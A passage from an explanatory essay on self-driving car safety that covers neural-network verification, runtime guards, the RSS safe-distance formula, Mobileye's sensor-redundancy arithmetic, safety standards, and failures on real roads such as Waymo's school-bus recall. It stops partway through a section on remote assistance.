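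The simplest such calculation is interval bound propagation. It treats every value in the network as a range with a centre c and a radius r, and works out each neuron's range from the ranges of its inputs. For a neuron with two inputs and weights w₁ and w₂:

centre = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

radius = |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂

Suppose a toy braking network receives the inputs 0.6 and 0.4, and each may change by up to 0.1. One neuron adds the inputs, and the other subtracts the second input from the first. Each neuron then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the car brakes if the output exceeds 0.5.

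1. The first input lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The adding neuron has centre 1.0 and radius 0.2, so its value lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. The subtracting neuron has centre 0.2 and radius 0.2, so its value lies between 0 and 0.4. The ReLUs change neither range.
4. The output therefore lies between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

Since 0.4 is below the threshold, the calculation can't guarantee that the car brakes. The car does always brake, though, because the output equals twice the second input and so never falls below 0.6. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other, and no single input produces both. If each input may change by only 0.05, the lower bound rises to 0.6 and the proof succeeds.

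A complete method always reaches the right answer, given enough time. It splits the problem into cases, one for each combination of ReLUs that pass their value on and ReLUs that return zero. Within each case the network is linear, so a solver can find the exact minimum of its output. The toy network needs only one case, but a network with 50 undecided ReLUs could need 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

The problem is NP-hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations, so no known method avoids this growth in general. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1. Combining such neurons with others that rule out in-between values can turn any logical formula into a network that outputs 1 for some input only if the formula can be true. A fast verifier for all networks could therefore quickly determine whether any logical formula can be true,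 which computer scientists generally believe to be impossible.

Certified training can make a network easier to verify by lowering the worst loss that the bounds allow. Gowal and colleagues combined this worst-case loss with the ordinary one and slowly raised the size of the allowed image changes from zero. A solver then proved that their best CIFAR-10 network classified 32% of test images correctly under any change of up to 8 on the colour scale. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the proven figure was 6% for changes of up to 1. Similar guarantees for the small wheeled robot's laser network also reduced its accuracy.

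An annual competition tests how far verification tools have come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 3,618 test problems, including these:

| Network | Number of weights | What the tool must prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The output stays within limits for ranges of five inputs |
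| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same under changes of up to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label stays the same under changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | The estimated distance stays close to the requested one |
| VGGNet-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one pixel and the whole image changes |

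The list includes networks that have been posed as verification problems, whether or not any tool has solved them. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since changing one pixel of a large network's input may leave most of its ReLUs fixed on or off. The vision transformers are tiny because their designers removed layers to make them easier to verify, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo has more than 100,000 times as many weights as these transformers. Ladner and colleagues also note that many tools analyse networks as if their arithmetic were exact, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers.

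### Properties that nobody can write down

Larger and faster tools would still need a formal property to check, and nobody can write the one a car needs. The image properties in the competition mostly have the form "every image close to this photograph gets the same label". A car needs a property more like "whenever a pedestrian is in the road, brake", which covers every possible image of a pedestrian. Stating it would require a formula over pixels for "a pedestrian is present", and such a formula could detect pedestrians without a network.

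The collision-avoidance network does not have this problem because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. The image generator in the table is an attempt to give camera-based networks the same advantage. It draws a vehicle at a requested distance, with four further numbers controlling the surroundings, and passes the picture to a second network that estimates the distance. "The vehicle is between 20 and 21 metres away" then becomes a range for one of five inputs. But the resulting proof applies only to pictures the generator can draw, so it does not cover, for example, an overturned lorry that the generator never learned to draw.

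Proof is therefore most useful for the parts of a car that work with distances and speeds, and engineers can put such a part between the network and the brakes.

### Guards that take over

The usual design for a runtime guard is called Simplex. Engineers developed it in the 1990s to upgrade control systems without having to trust the new software. It has a capable but untrusted controller, a simple, verified one, and a switch that selects between them. The fallback that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe for Alpamayo follows this pattern.

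The switch must act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its simple controller can brake at 5 m/s². The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. If the switch checks the distance every tenth of a second, the car covers two metres between checks, so the switch must hand over control while a stationary obstacle is still at least 42 metres away. The car will then stop in time whatever the network outputs, provided that the brakes work and the measured distance is right.

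*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a layer that replaces a learned driving planner's path with a fallback if the path would leave the road, hit a stationary object or another road user's predicted position, or require impossible steering. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%.

Stopping is not always safe. A robot arm can usually stop safely where it is, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard, so its fallback needs a route to a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the logic for handing over between redundant systems can itself fail, and that research on safety algorithms seldom covers such failures.

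### A formula for keeping a safe distance

A guard also needs a rule for when a path is dangerous. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, devised at Mobileye. It turns five common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is:

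d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v_f² ÷ (2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case that RSS considers reasonable, in which the front car brakes at rate B while the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds, then brakes at only b. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The gap is:

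d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 ≈ 79 metres

That is 2.6 seconds of driving, more than many drivers leave on a busy motorway. The gap falls to 39 metres if the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², and rises to 135 metres if it must assume the front car can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine how society balances safety against traffic flow.

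Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof works from one safe moment to the next, and shows that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way cannot hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a computer-checked proof to confirm the result for driving in a straight line, and carries the proof over to working code.

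On its website, Mobileye goes further and states a goal of "zero events" caused by the car's driving decisions. That guarantee covers only crashes for which the car is to blame. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible, and it allows the car to approach the crossing at normal speed. Some allowance is unavoidable, since a car that assumed everyone might step out or swerve at any moment could hardly move. But a car could obey RSS perfectly and still kill people whom a more cautious driver would not have hit.

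RSS can also brake harshly and leave the car stuck. In the tests reported in *The Safety Shell* (2023), it had to brake at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop, and the car could not continue in any test where an object stayed in front of it. A design that could switch to a third independent system needed such hard braking in only one test, and only at speeds above 10 m/s.

### Two channels and a shared cause

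RSS relies on measurements of other road users' positions and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensing mistakes can still cause crashes. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* addresses this problem with two sensing channels, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each channel builds a complete picture of the surroundings and can drive a car without the other.

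According to an article carried by MacSurfer, Mobileye argues that if each of two channels makes a serious error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two together should do so no more than once in about a billion hours. This estimate multiplies 30,000 by 30,000, which gives 900 million, and counts a joint failure whenever both channels fail within the same hour. If the failures are independent, it may be pessimistic, because most errors last for seconds and two in the same hour would rarely overlap.

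The article objects that the failures may not be independent. Suppose that a share s of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both. Then:

chance that both fail in an hour ≈ s × p + p²

With s at 1%, the first term is 0.01 ÷ 30,000, or one in three million, and the second term hardly matters. The channels then fail together 300 times as often as the claim allows. The last column of the table shows what this would mean for a fleet of 100,000 driverless shuttles that each drive five hours a day, an example imagined by Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, in the company's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*.

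| Share of failures with a shared cause | Hours between joint failures | Time between joint failures in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 million | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 29 million | 2 months |
| 1% | 3 million | 6 days |
| 10% | 300,000 | 14 hours |

Shashua wants at least 50 million hours between failures, which he puts at 1,000 times the human figure for crashes with injuries. The system could reach that target only if no more than about one failure in 1,800 had a shared cause. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 5,300 failures of one channel without a joint failure. That means about 160 million hours of driving, slightly more than the roughly 150 million needed to test the complete system directly. As in Mobileye's 2016 argument, the advertised saving in test hours comes from assuming that the channels fail independently, instead of measuring whether they do.

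The 2017 paper's formula keeps the constant c that Mobileye used in 2016 to allow for related failures, whereas the company's later marketing web page leaves it out and multiplies the two probabilities. If 1% of failures have a shared cause, c is 300. The paper justifies a low value by the physical differences between sensors. Radar copes with bad weather but may be confused by metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects but struggle in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there.

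These reasons apply to the sensors and much less to the networks that interpret them. If the same company labels the training data for both channels and leaves the same kind of vehicle out of both sets, both networks may miss it. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) also says that both channels apply RSS, so a badly chosen braking value would affect both. If 1% of a channel's failures have a cause shared with the other, the pair still fails only a hundredth as often as one channel alone, which is a large gain but far short of the 30,000-fold gain claimed.

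The car also has to decide what to do when its channels disagree. With two channels, braking whenever either reports danger would cause many needless stops. With three, the car can follow the majority, but a majority vote makes no sense for a question such as where the lane runs. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, propose a primary system that gives an answer, a guardian that checks whether the answer is valid, and a fallback whose answer the car uses if the guardian rejects the first. A wrong answer then requires at least two of the three to fail. If each fails independently with probability ε, the risk is at most about 3ε², or three in a million when ε is one in a thousand. A shared cause of failure weakens this result in the same way.

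### What the companies disagree about

Waymo, Mobileye and GM argue for some explicit structure around or inside the network, while Tesla and Wayve put more trust in a single network. The table's descriptions of the first three designs come from the companies themselves, and those of the other two come from Understanding AI's reporting.

| Company | Driving network | Structure or checks | Commercial interest |
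|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Trained jointly, with objects and road layout among its outputs | Separate validation layer in the car | A long testing record that newer rivals lack |
| Mobileye | Separate systems for different sensors | Primary, guardian and fallback; RSS | Also sells its camera channel for driver assistance |
| GM | Trained jointly, with tracked objects and a map among its outputs | Guardrails on the planned path | Wants one system to serve all its models |
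| Tesla | Single network | No separate check described | Hopes for self-driving support its share price |
| Wayve | Single network | "Safety expert sub-system", without details | Raised $1 billion on the promise of a new approach |

The case for a single network is that people cannot list everything a driver needs to know. If one stage passes on only the type, position and speed of each object, other useful information is lost, such as the fact that a pedestrian is looking at a phone. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that the company's old modular code was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla and Wayve also expect simple designs to eventually perform best because they improve most with more data and computing power.

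Waymo accepts much of this. In the design it published in December 2025, the parts of the network are trained together and pass each other learned codes with no fixed meaning, which avoids losing information through a hand-written interface. The network also outputs objects and road layout in a form that engineers and other software can check. One part combines sensor data for quick reactions, and a slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the slower model can suggest another route even if the road is physically clear.

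Waymo rejects pure end-to-end control because nobody can easily see how such a system reaches its decisions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, calls a separate validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless service. This layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a monolithic network is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

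Agarwal (2026), who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, argues in *Compound AI* that a guard around an end-to-end network is an improvement but not enough, because the network inside remains hard to understand and validate and still needs a great deal of data. GM's design therefore adds readable outputs inside the network, which help to train it and inform the guardrails. This makes the design much like Waymo's. Agarwal gives no measurements of how much the extra structure helps.

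Mobileye makes the most detailed case against a single network. One of its arguments assumes that radar and lidar data are easy to learn from, that camera data are hard, and that each sensor is independently wrong in one case in a thousand. A network trained on all three soon learns to use radar and lidar. The camera can then improve its answers only when those two disagree, in about one example in 500, so the network learns to use the camera extremely slowly. Training a separate system on each sensor and taking a majority vote avoids the delay. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz prove this for an artificial problem with five binary inputs. A developer could probably also avoid the delay within joint training, by training the network to make an additional prediction from the camera alone.

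Fixing rare failures one by one could take years. In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine 1,000 kinds of failure, each occurring once in a billion hours, and a million cars that each drive an hour a day. The fleet would have about one failure a day. Making the cars ten times as safe means fixing 900 of the kinds, which they estimate would take about three years. That estimate is too low even on their own assumptions, because each fix lengthens the average wait for the next failure. The expected time is about 2,300 days, or more than six years. They admit that nobody knows whether real failures are distributed like this.

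They also argue that removing hand-written rules from the car only moves them elsewhere. For example, Tesla had to remove rolling stops at stop signs from its training data because the network would have copied them. But they concede that a network with a second output for detected objects is still technically end-to-end. One of several redundant components in Mobileye's own system outputs control commands directly.

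Understanding AI suggests that Tesla and Wayve may play down the structure in their systems because investors like the simpler story. None of the company posts compares otherwise identical cars with and without the recommended structure, so they explain the designs but don't show how much the structure helps.

### When the guard depends on learned perception

One objection to guards is that they may still depend on neural networks for perception. The proof behind RSS assumes that the positions and speeds of other road users are known correctly, but in practice neural networks estimate them. If those networks miss a pedestrian, a path through the place where the pedestrian is standing will pass the RSS check. Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based too. Its December 2025 post says that the driving network generates signals for checking paths, and neither post says whether the layer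 has its own perception.

One reply is that the guard has an easier job, because it has to detect a solid obstacle but not tell whether it is a cow or a sofa. Laser or radar measurements can often detect one without a network trained to name objects. Perception is also easier to test than driving. As Mobileye points out, a car either was in front or wasn't, so developers can count the errors on recordings, whereas people may disagree about whether a driver should have yielded.

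Many perception errors are harmless as well. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, gives the example of an object that a sensor misses in one frame out of 60. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from Mobileye, calculates from recorded traffic on German motorways that a million hours between collisions requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵. The required rate depends on how often critical situations arise, so it would differ in a city.

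A guard can also do harm by braking for objects that don't exist. Weast treats this mainly as a matter of comfort, because the car behind should be keeping a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it dangerous at high speed, which is more realistic, since drivers often follow too closely. A more sensitive guard therefore misses fewer obstacles but makes more needless emergency stops.

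The case for a guard that checks distance holds for large, solid objects when the guard has its own sensor and software. It is weaker when the guard uses the same list of objects as the driving network, because the two then share most of their failures. Such a guard also doesn't catch mistakes unrelated to distance, and one that enforces lane markings will block the correct action when a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road.

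### What safety standards ask of a learned component

The older car standard ISO 26262 covers broken hardware and faulty software. A network can cause a crash without either, so ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. Developers must identify the conditions that trigger such failures, look for ones they have not thought of, and show that no unreasonable risk remains. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that Mobileye considers failing to handle a baby lying on the road an unreasonable risk, and failing to handle two simultaneous flat tyres a reasonable one.

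ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies this approach to AI components. Under this specification, developers should set safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit its operational design domain (the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work), and keep monitoring it after release. Under UL 4600, an American standard for driverless products, developers should produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. They can choose their own design, but an independent assessor should examine the argument.

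The UN rules bind manufacturers in countries that apply them. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The approval authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety and tests the vehicle on a track and on the road. The UN's more general rules for automated driving also require a safety case and reporting from vehicles in service.

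None of these documents sets a maximum error rate for a network, requires a mathematical proof of its behaviour or prohibits end-to-end training. The manufacturer must instead argue that the whole vehicle is safe enough. ISO 26262 does address the weak point in Mobileye's calculation, by requiring engineers who divide a safety requirement between two channels to analyse the failures that both could share and justify treating the channels as independent.

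## Rare situations that deployed self-driving vehicles got wrong

Failures on public roads reflect how the whole system performed, including its safeguards and remote support staff. They are harder to interpret than laboratory failures because nobody can repeat the drive with only one thing changed. An assessor can still ask what was unusual about the situation, which part of the system failed, what the company changed, and whether the change worked.

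In the United States, two federal agencies produce much of the evidence on these failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a recall, which for a self-driving car usually means a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates causes and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. Companies must file a report when they recall a vehicle. Opening an investigation does not establish fault, and a recall report is the company's own account, so neither is conclusive.

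### Two early crashes, stage by stage

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. People often cross roads away from crossings, but Uber's software made no allowance for it. According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software's label for her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left it calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid needless stops. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

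Detection therefore worked, but classification, prediction, the braking rule and human supervision all failed. Uber later removed the delay and allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It sold its self-driving division in 2020 without having launched a driverless service, so those changes got little testing on the road.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then pulled over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and its recall report traced the dragging to the subsystem that detects collisions, which had misclassified the impact as one from the side. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact. A software update made the cars stay where they were after a collision of this kind.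 The update was never properly tested, because Cruise did not return to driverless service before GM gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

In both the Uber and Cruise crashes, hand-written rules that were sensible in ordinary traffic made a rare situation worse. Neither crash is evidence against end-to-end training, because Uber's system had separate stages for classifying and predicting, and Cruise's had a separate collision detector, according to the company's report.

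### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that unfolds from the side of the bus, is out. They must wait until the signals are off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo car that failed to wait in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car came out of a side street next to the bus and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and away past the stop arm on the other side.

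According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency had only this one incident on file, but it thought there had very likely been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

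The Austin Independent School District in Texas soon found Waymo cars passing its school buses. It had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, mainly to catch human drivers. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, but the district's police checked the footage after the news from Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), put the total at 19 violations by 20 November, or about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. In one case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

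According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software has features that keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users are about to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

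According to this account, the cars recognised the bus and slowed or stopped for it. The mistake began in prediction and became dangerous in planning, where the software prioritised clearing the way over staying still. Each rule was reasonable by itself, and the rules conflicted only after engineers changed a different part of the system.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The correction made staying still for a school bus a higher priority than clearing the way, and it reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

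This does not appear to have been the only fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but the Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, the first in August. Waymo may not have known of all of them when it wrote its report. However, Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations "since May 2025", and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

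### Violations after the update

On 5 November Waymo told the Austin district that it had updated its software to resolve the problem. The district's letter cites five later violations as proof that the update was not working. They are weak evidence, because the latest was on 14 November and the update did not reach every car until the 17th, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software.

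Later violations are harder to excuse. The district had issued its 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Early that month it lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January 2026 the total was 24. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused.

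The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January. Its preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January that had little in common with the fault in the recall:

1. A bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.
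2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus on its own side of the road.
3. The car sent a question to remote assistance, the people at a distance who advise a driverless vehicle when it asks for help: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. While it waited, another human driver overtook it and passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
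6. The car drove past the bus, and the driver behind followed.

The car's first response was correct, and better than that of the human drivers around it. Its software's confidence about a bus in clear daylight was apparently too low for the car to act on its own, so perception may have been part of the problem. But a person made the error that set the car moving, and nothing in the system overruled it. The main correction in the November update would not have prevented this, because it applied to cars whose software calculated that they were blocking another vehicle. The update also included other improvements around stopped school buses, which Waymo did not specify in its recall report, but these were evidently not enough.

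Violations continued until at least 25 March, when a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that was loading children. The NTSB added that case to its inquiry (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), so the board may not name a probable cause before 2027 or 2028.

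On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 cars. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when every car had the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency keeps the total confidential. If that total includes Austin's 19 violations from before the update was complete, there must have been at least 20 incidents afterwards. Austin had added only five by mid-January, so the rest must have happened later or elsewhere.

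The update may have made a difference even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the later incidents may come from nearly a year. Comparing the two periods would require knowing how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each, which NHTSA asked for in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

In response to the new query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If so, later changes may have worked where the recall did not. But schools close for the summer, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby, so having no citations is weaker evidence of improvement than having no violations would be.

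### Why a familiar object caused lasting trouble

Several separate causes explain the school-bus violations better than a shortage of examples does. School buses are common, and Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with them every week (Carrier Management (2026)). According to the recall, two rules conflicted. In the January incident, a person gave a wrong answer, and in Atlanta, if Waymo is right, the car could not see the signals. Correcting one of these causes leaves the others in place, but anyone counting only violations would see a single persistent problem.

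The rule is also harder for a machine than it sounds. Education Week notes that state laws differ on when traffic must stop on multi-lane roads. The meaning of a stop sign also depends on what it is attached to. Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a driver stops at a sign on a fixed pole and then goes, but must stay put for one held by a construction worker. On a school bus, the driver must wait if the sign is extended and can ignore it if it is folded back.

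Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign. A network trained on far more ordinary stop signs than stop arms could have learned to do this, which would be another case of relying on the wrong cue. However, the official records contain no evidence for this explanation, and Waymo's report gives a different reason for stopping and then driving on.

Rare errors in a common situation are also hard to catch in a short test. Suppose that a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, and that the four-hour test in Austin included 100 approaches. The chance of seeing no failure at all would be:

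0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

A successful test would then have provided almost no evidence. About 3,000 encounters without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate was below one in 1,000. A fleet that meets thousands of buses a week could collect them quickly, provided that its monitoring detected violations. Waymo's monitoring did detect an incident on 22 September that led to no citation, but the public learned how common the problem was from cameras on the buses.

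Human drivers also pass stopped buses. Cameras on Austin's buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's cars made 24 in roughly half a school year, which at that rate is about 0.7% of the total. They do better than human drivers only if they make up more than 0.7% of the traffic that meets stopped buses. Waymo said after the November update that its cars performed better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if this is true, it does not explain why an error persisted after the company had identified it and announced a correction.

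### Whether end-to-end training was to blame

Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes such problems harder to correct. He thinks it produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering at the start, but that if the network learns a bad habit, developers may struggle to work out which training data would remove it. He calls this speculation, but it has some support from experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, in which cars got stuck more often as the researchers added data.

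The records on Waymo neither confirm nor refute it. Waymo trains its driving network jointly but surrounds it with other components. Its recall report describes a prediction method and a set of features for priority vehicles but does not specify which were learned. The engineers could at least trace the fault to a particular release and to the way two functions interacted, which would probably have been harder in a single opaque network. They seem to have corrected it by changing an order of priority. In the January incident, the deciding error was outside the network.

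According to Talk1370, the NTSB is also looking at Waymo cars that drove past lowered railway barriers and at one that went the wrong way on a university campus in Austin. NHTSA opened a further inquiry after a Waymo car injured a child in Santa Monica, California, in January (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). These reports, too, do not yet show which part of the system failed, if any did.

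Tesla describes the current version of its Full Self-Driving software as a single network, which should make it a better test of end-to-end control. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla released the single-network version to customers, so it cannot be blamed on that design. Poor visibility is also a sensing problem, since Tesla relies on cameras and a modular system with the same cameras would face the same glare.

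A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covers cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes, and how the cars behave at railway crossings. As with school buses, these situations are common and the rules are clear. Several of the red-light incidents took place at one junction in Maryland, where NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem. Such a fix could mean that the network has learned something general about signals, or only how to handle that junction. Tests at similar junctions that Tesla had not worked on would show which. The software requires a driver to supervise it, so each crash also involves a failure of supervision. Neither investigation had established a cause when it opened.

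### How many kinds of surprise there are

Koopman argues more broadly that correcting failures one at a time may never make a car safe enough. He calls this usual method "drive/fail/fix" in Safe Autonomy's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). Whether it works depends on how many different kinds of failure there are, which the overall failure rate does not show.

Suppose that a fleet meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, that there are K kinds of surprise, all equally common, and that developers permanently correct each kind as soon as they have seen it once. If m is the number of surprises the fleet would meet without any corrections, the chance that a particular kind has not yet appeared is e^(−m/K). The corrections therefore achieve:

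share of surprises removed = 1 − e^(−m/K)

After 270 million miles, m is 270.

| Kinds of surprise (K) | Average distance between surprises of one kind | Share removed after 270 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million miles | Practically all |
| 100 | 100 million miles | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1 billion miles | 24% |
| 100,000 | 100 billion miles | 0.27% |

All four fleets begin with the same failure rate, so a regulator who looked only at that rate could not tell them apart. In the fleet with 10 kinds of surprise, developers have corrected nearly all of them. In the fleet with 100,000, they have corrected about 270, and the cars still meet a surprise almost once every million miles. Correcting half of the 100,000 would take about 69 billion miles, or more than 600 years at the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in October 2025.

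On real roads, some kinds of surprise are more common than others, so developers eliminate the common ones first. A developer's failure records give some idea of how many kinds remain. The number is probably small if most new failures resemble old ones, but if nearly every failure is the first of its kind, most kinds have yet to appear, however long the fleet has been driving.

However, a learned system can apply one lesson to similar cases, as with the earlier estimate of how much driving data is enough. If each correction covers 1,000 similar kinds of surprise, the 100,000 kinds behave like 100 groups, and the share removed after 270 million miles rises from 0.27% to 93%. If each correction covers 100 similar kinds, the share is 24%. The dispute is therefore about how far a correction generalises, and a tenfold difference in that can be enough to settle it.

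Evidence from outside driving is discouraging. Go programs that had learned to resist one ring of stones lost to slightly different rings, and training robot arms against some disturbances did little to help them handle others. Large driving models have broader training, which may help them more. Koopman also thinks artificially generated training data will probably help with unusual combinations of familiar things, but not enough. He believes a tolerable level of remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

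The school bus failures do not fit his argument easily. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that every mistake not caused by defective equipment is by definition an edge case. This means no failure could count against the theory. Waymo's recall report describes a failure that began when engineers changed the software, in a situation its cars already met every week. Rerunning old encounters with school buses before the release might have prevented it, while more driving data would not necessarily have done so.

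The calculation also counts every surprise as a failure. A car that detects something odd and slows down can get through many situations it has never seen, as people do. Koopman describes seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He slowed down because something looked wrong, and only then worked out that a leash he could not see was stretched between them. He argues that a self-driving car needs a way to detect that it has met something new.

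### Remote assistance and how it fails

Robotaxi companies now deal with many of these situations by letting the car ask a person. The car does the driving, and a remote agent answers questions such as whether a traffic light is red. Koopman considers this reasonable, and thinks robotaxis could not yet operate in general use without it. But he rejects the idea that the agents merely offer optional advice, because the car's safety depends on their answers. For the arrangement to work:

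- the car has to know when to ask, although networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations;
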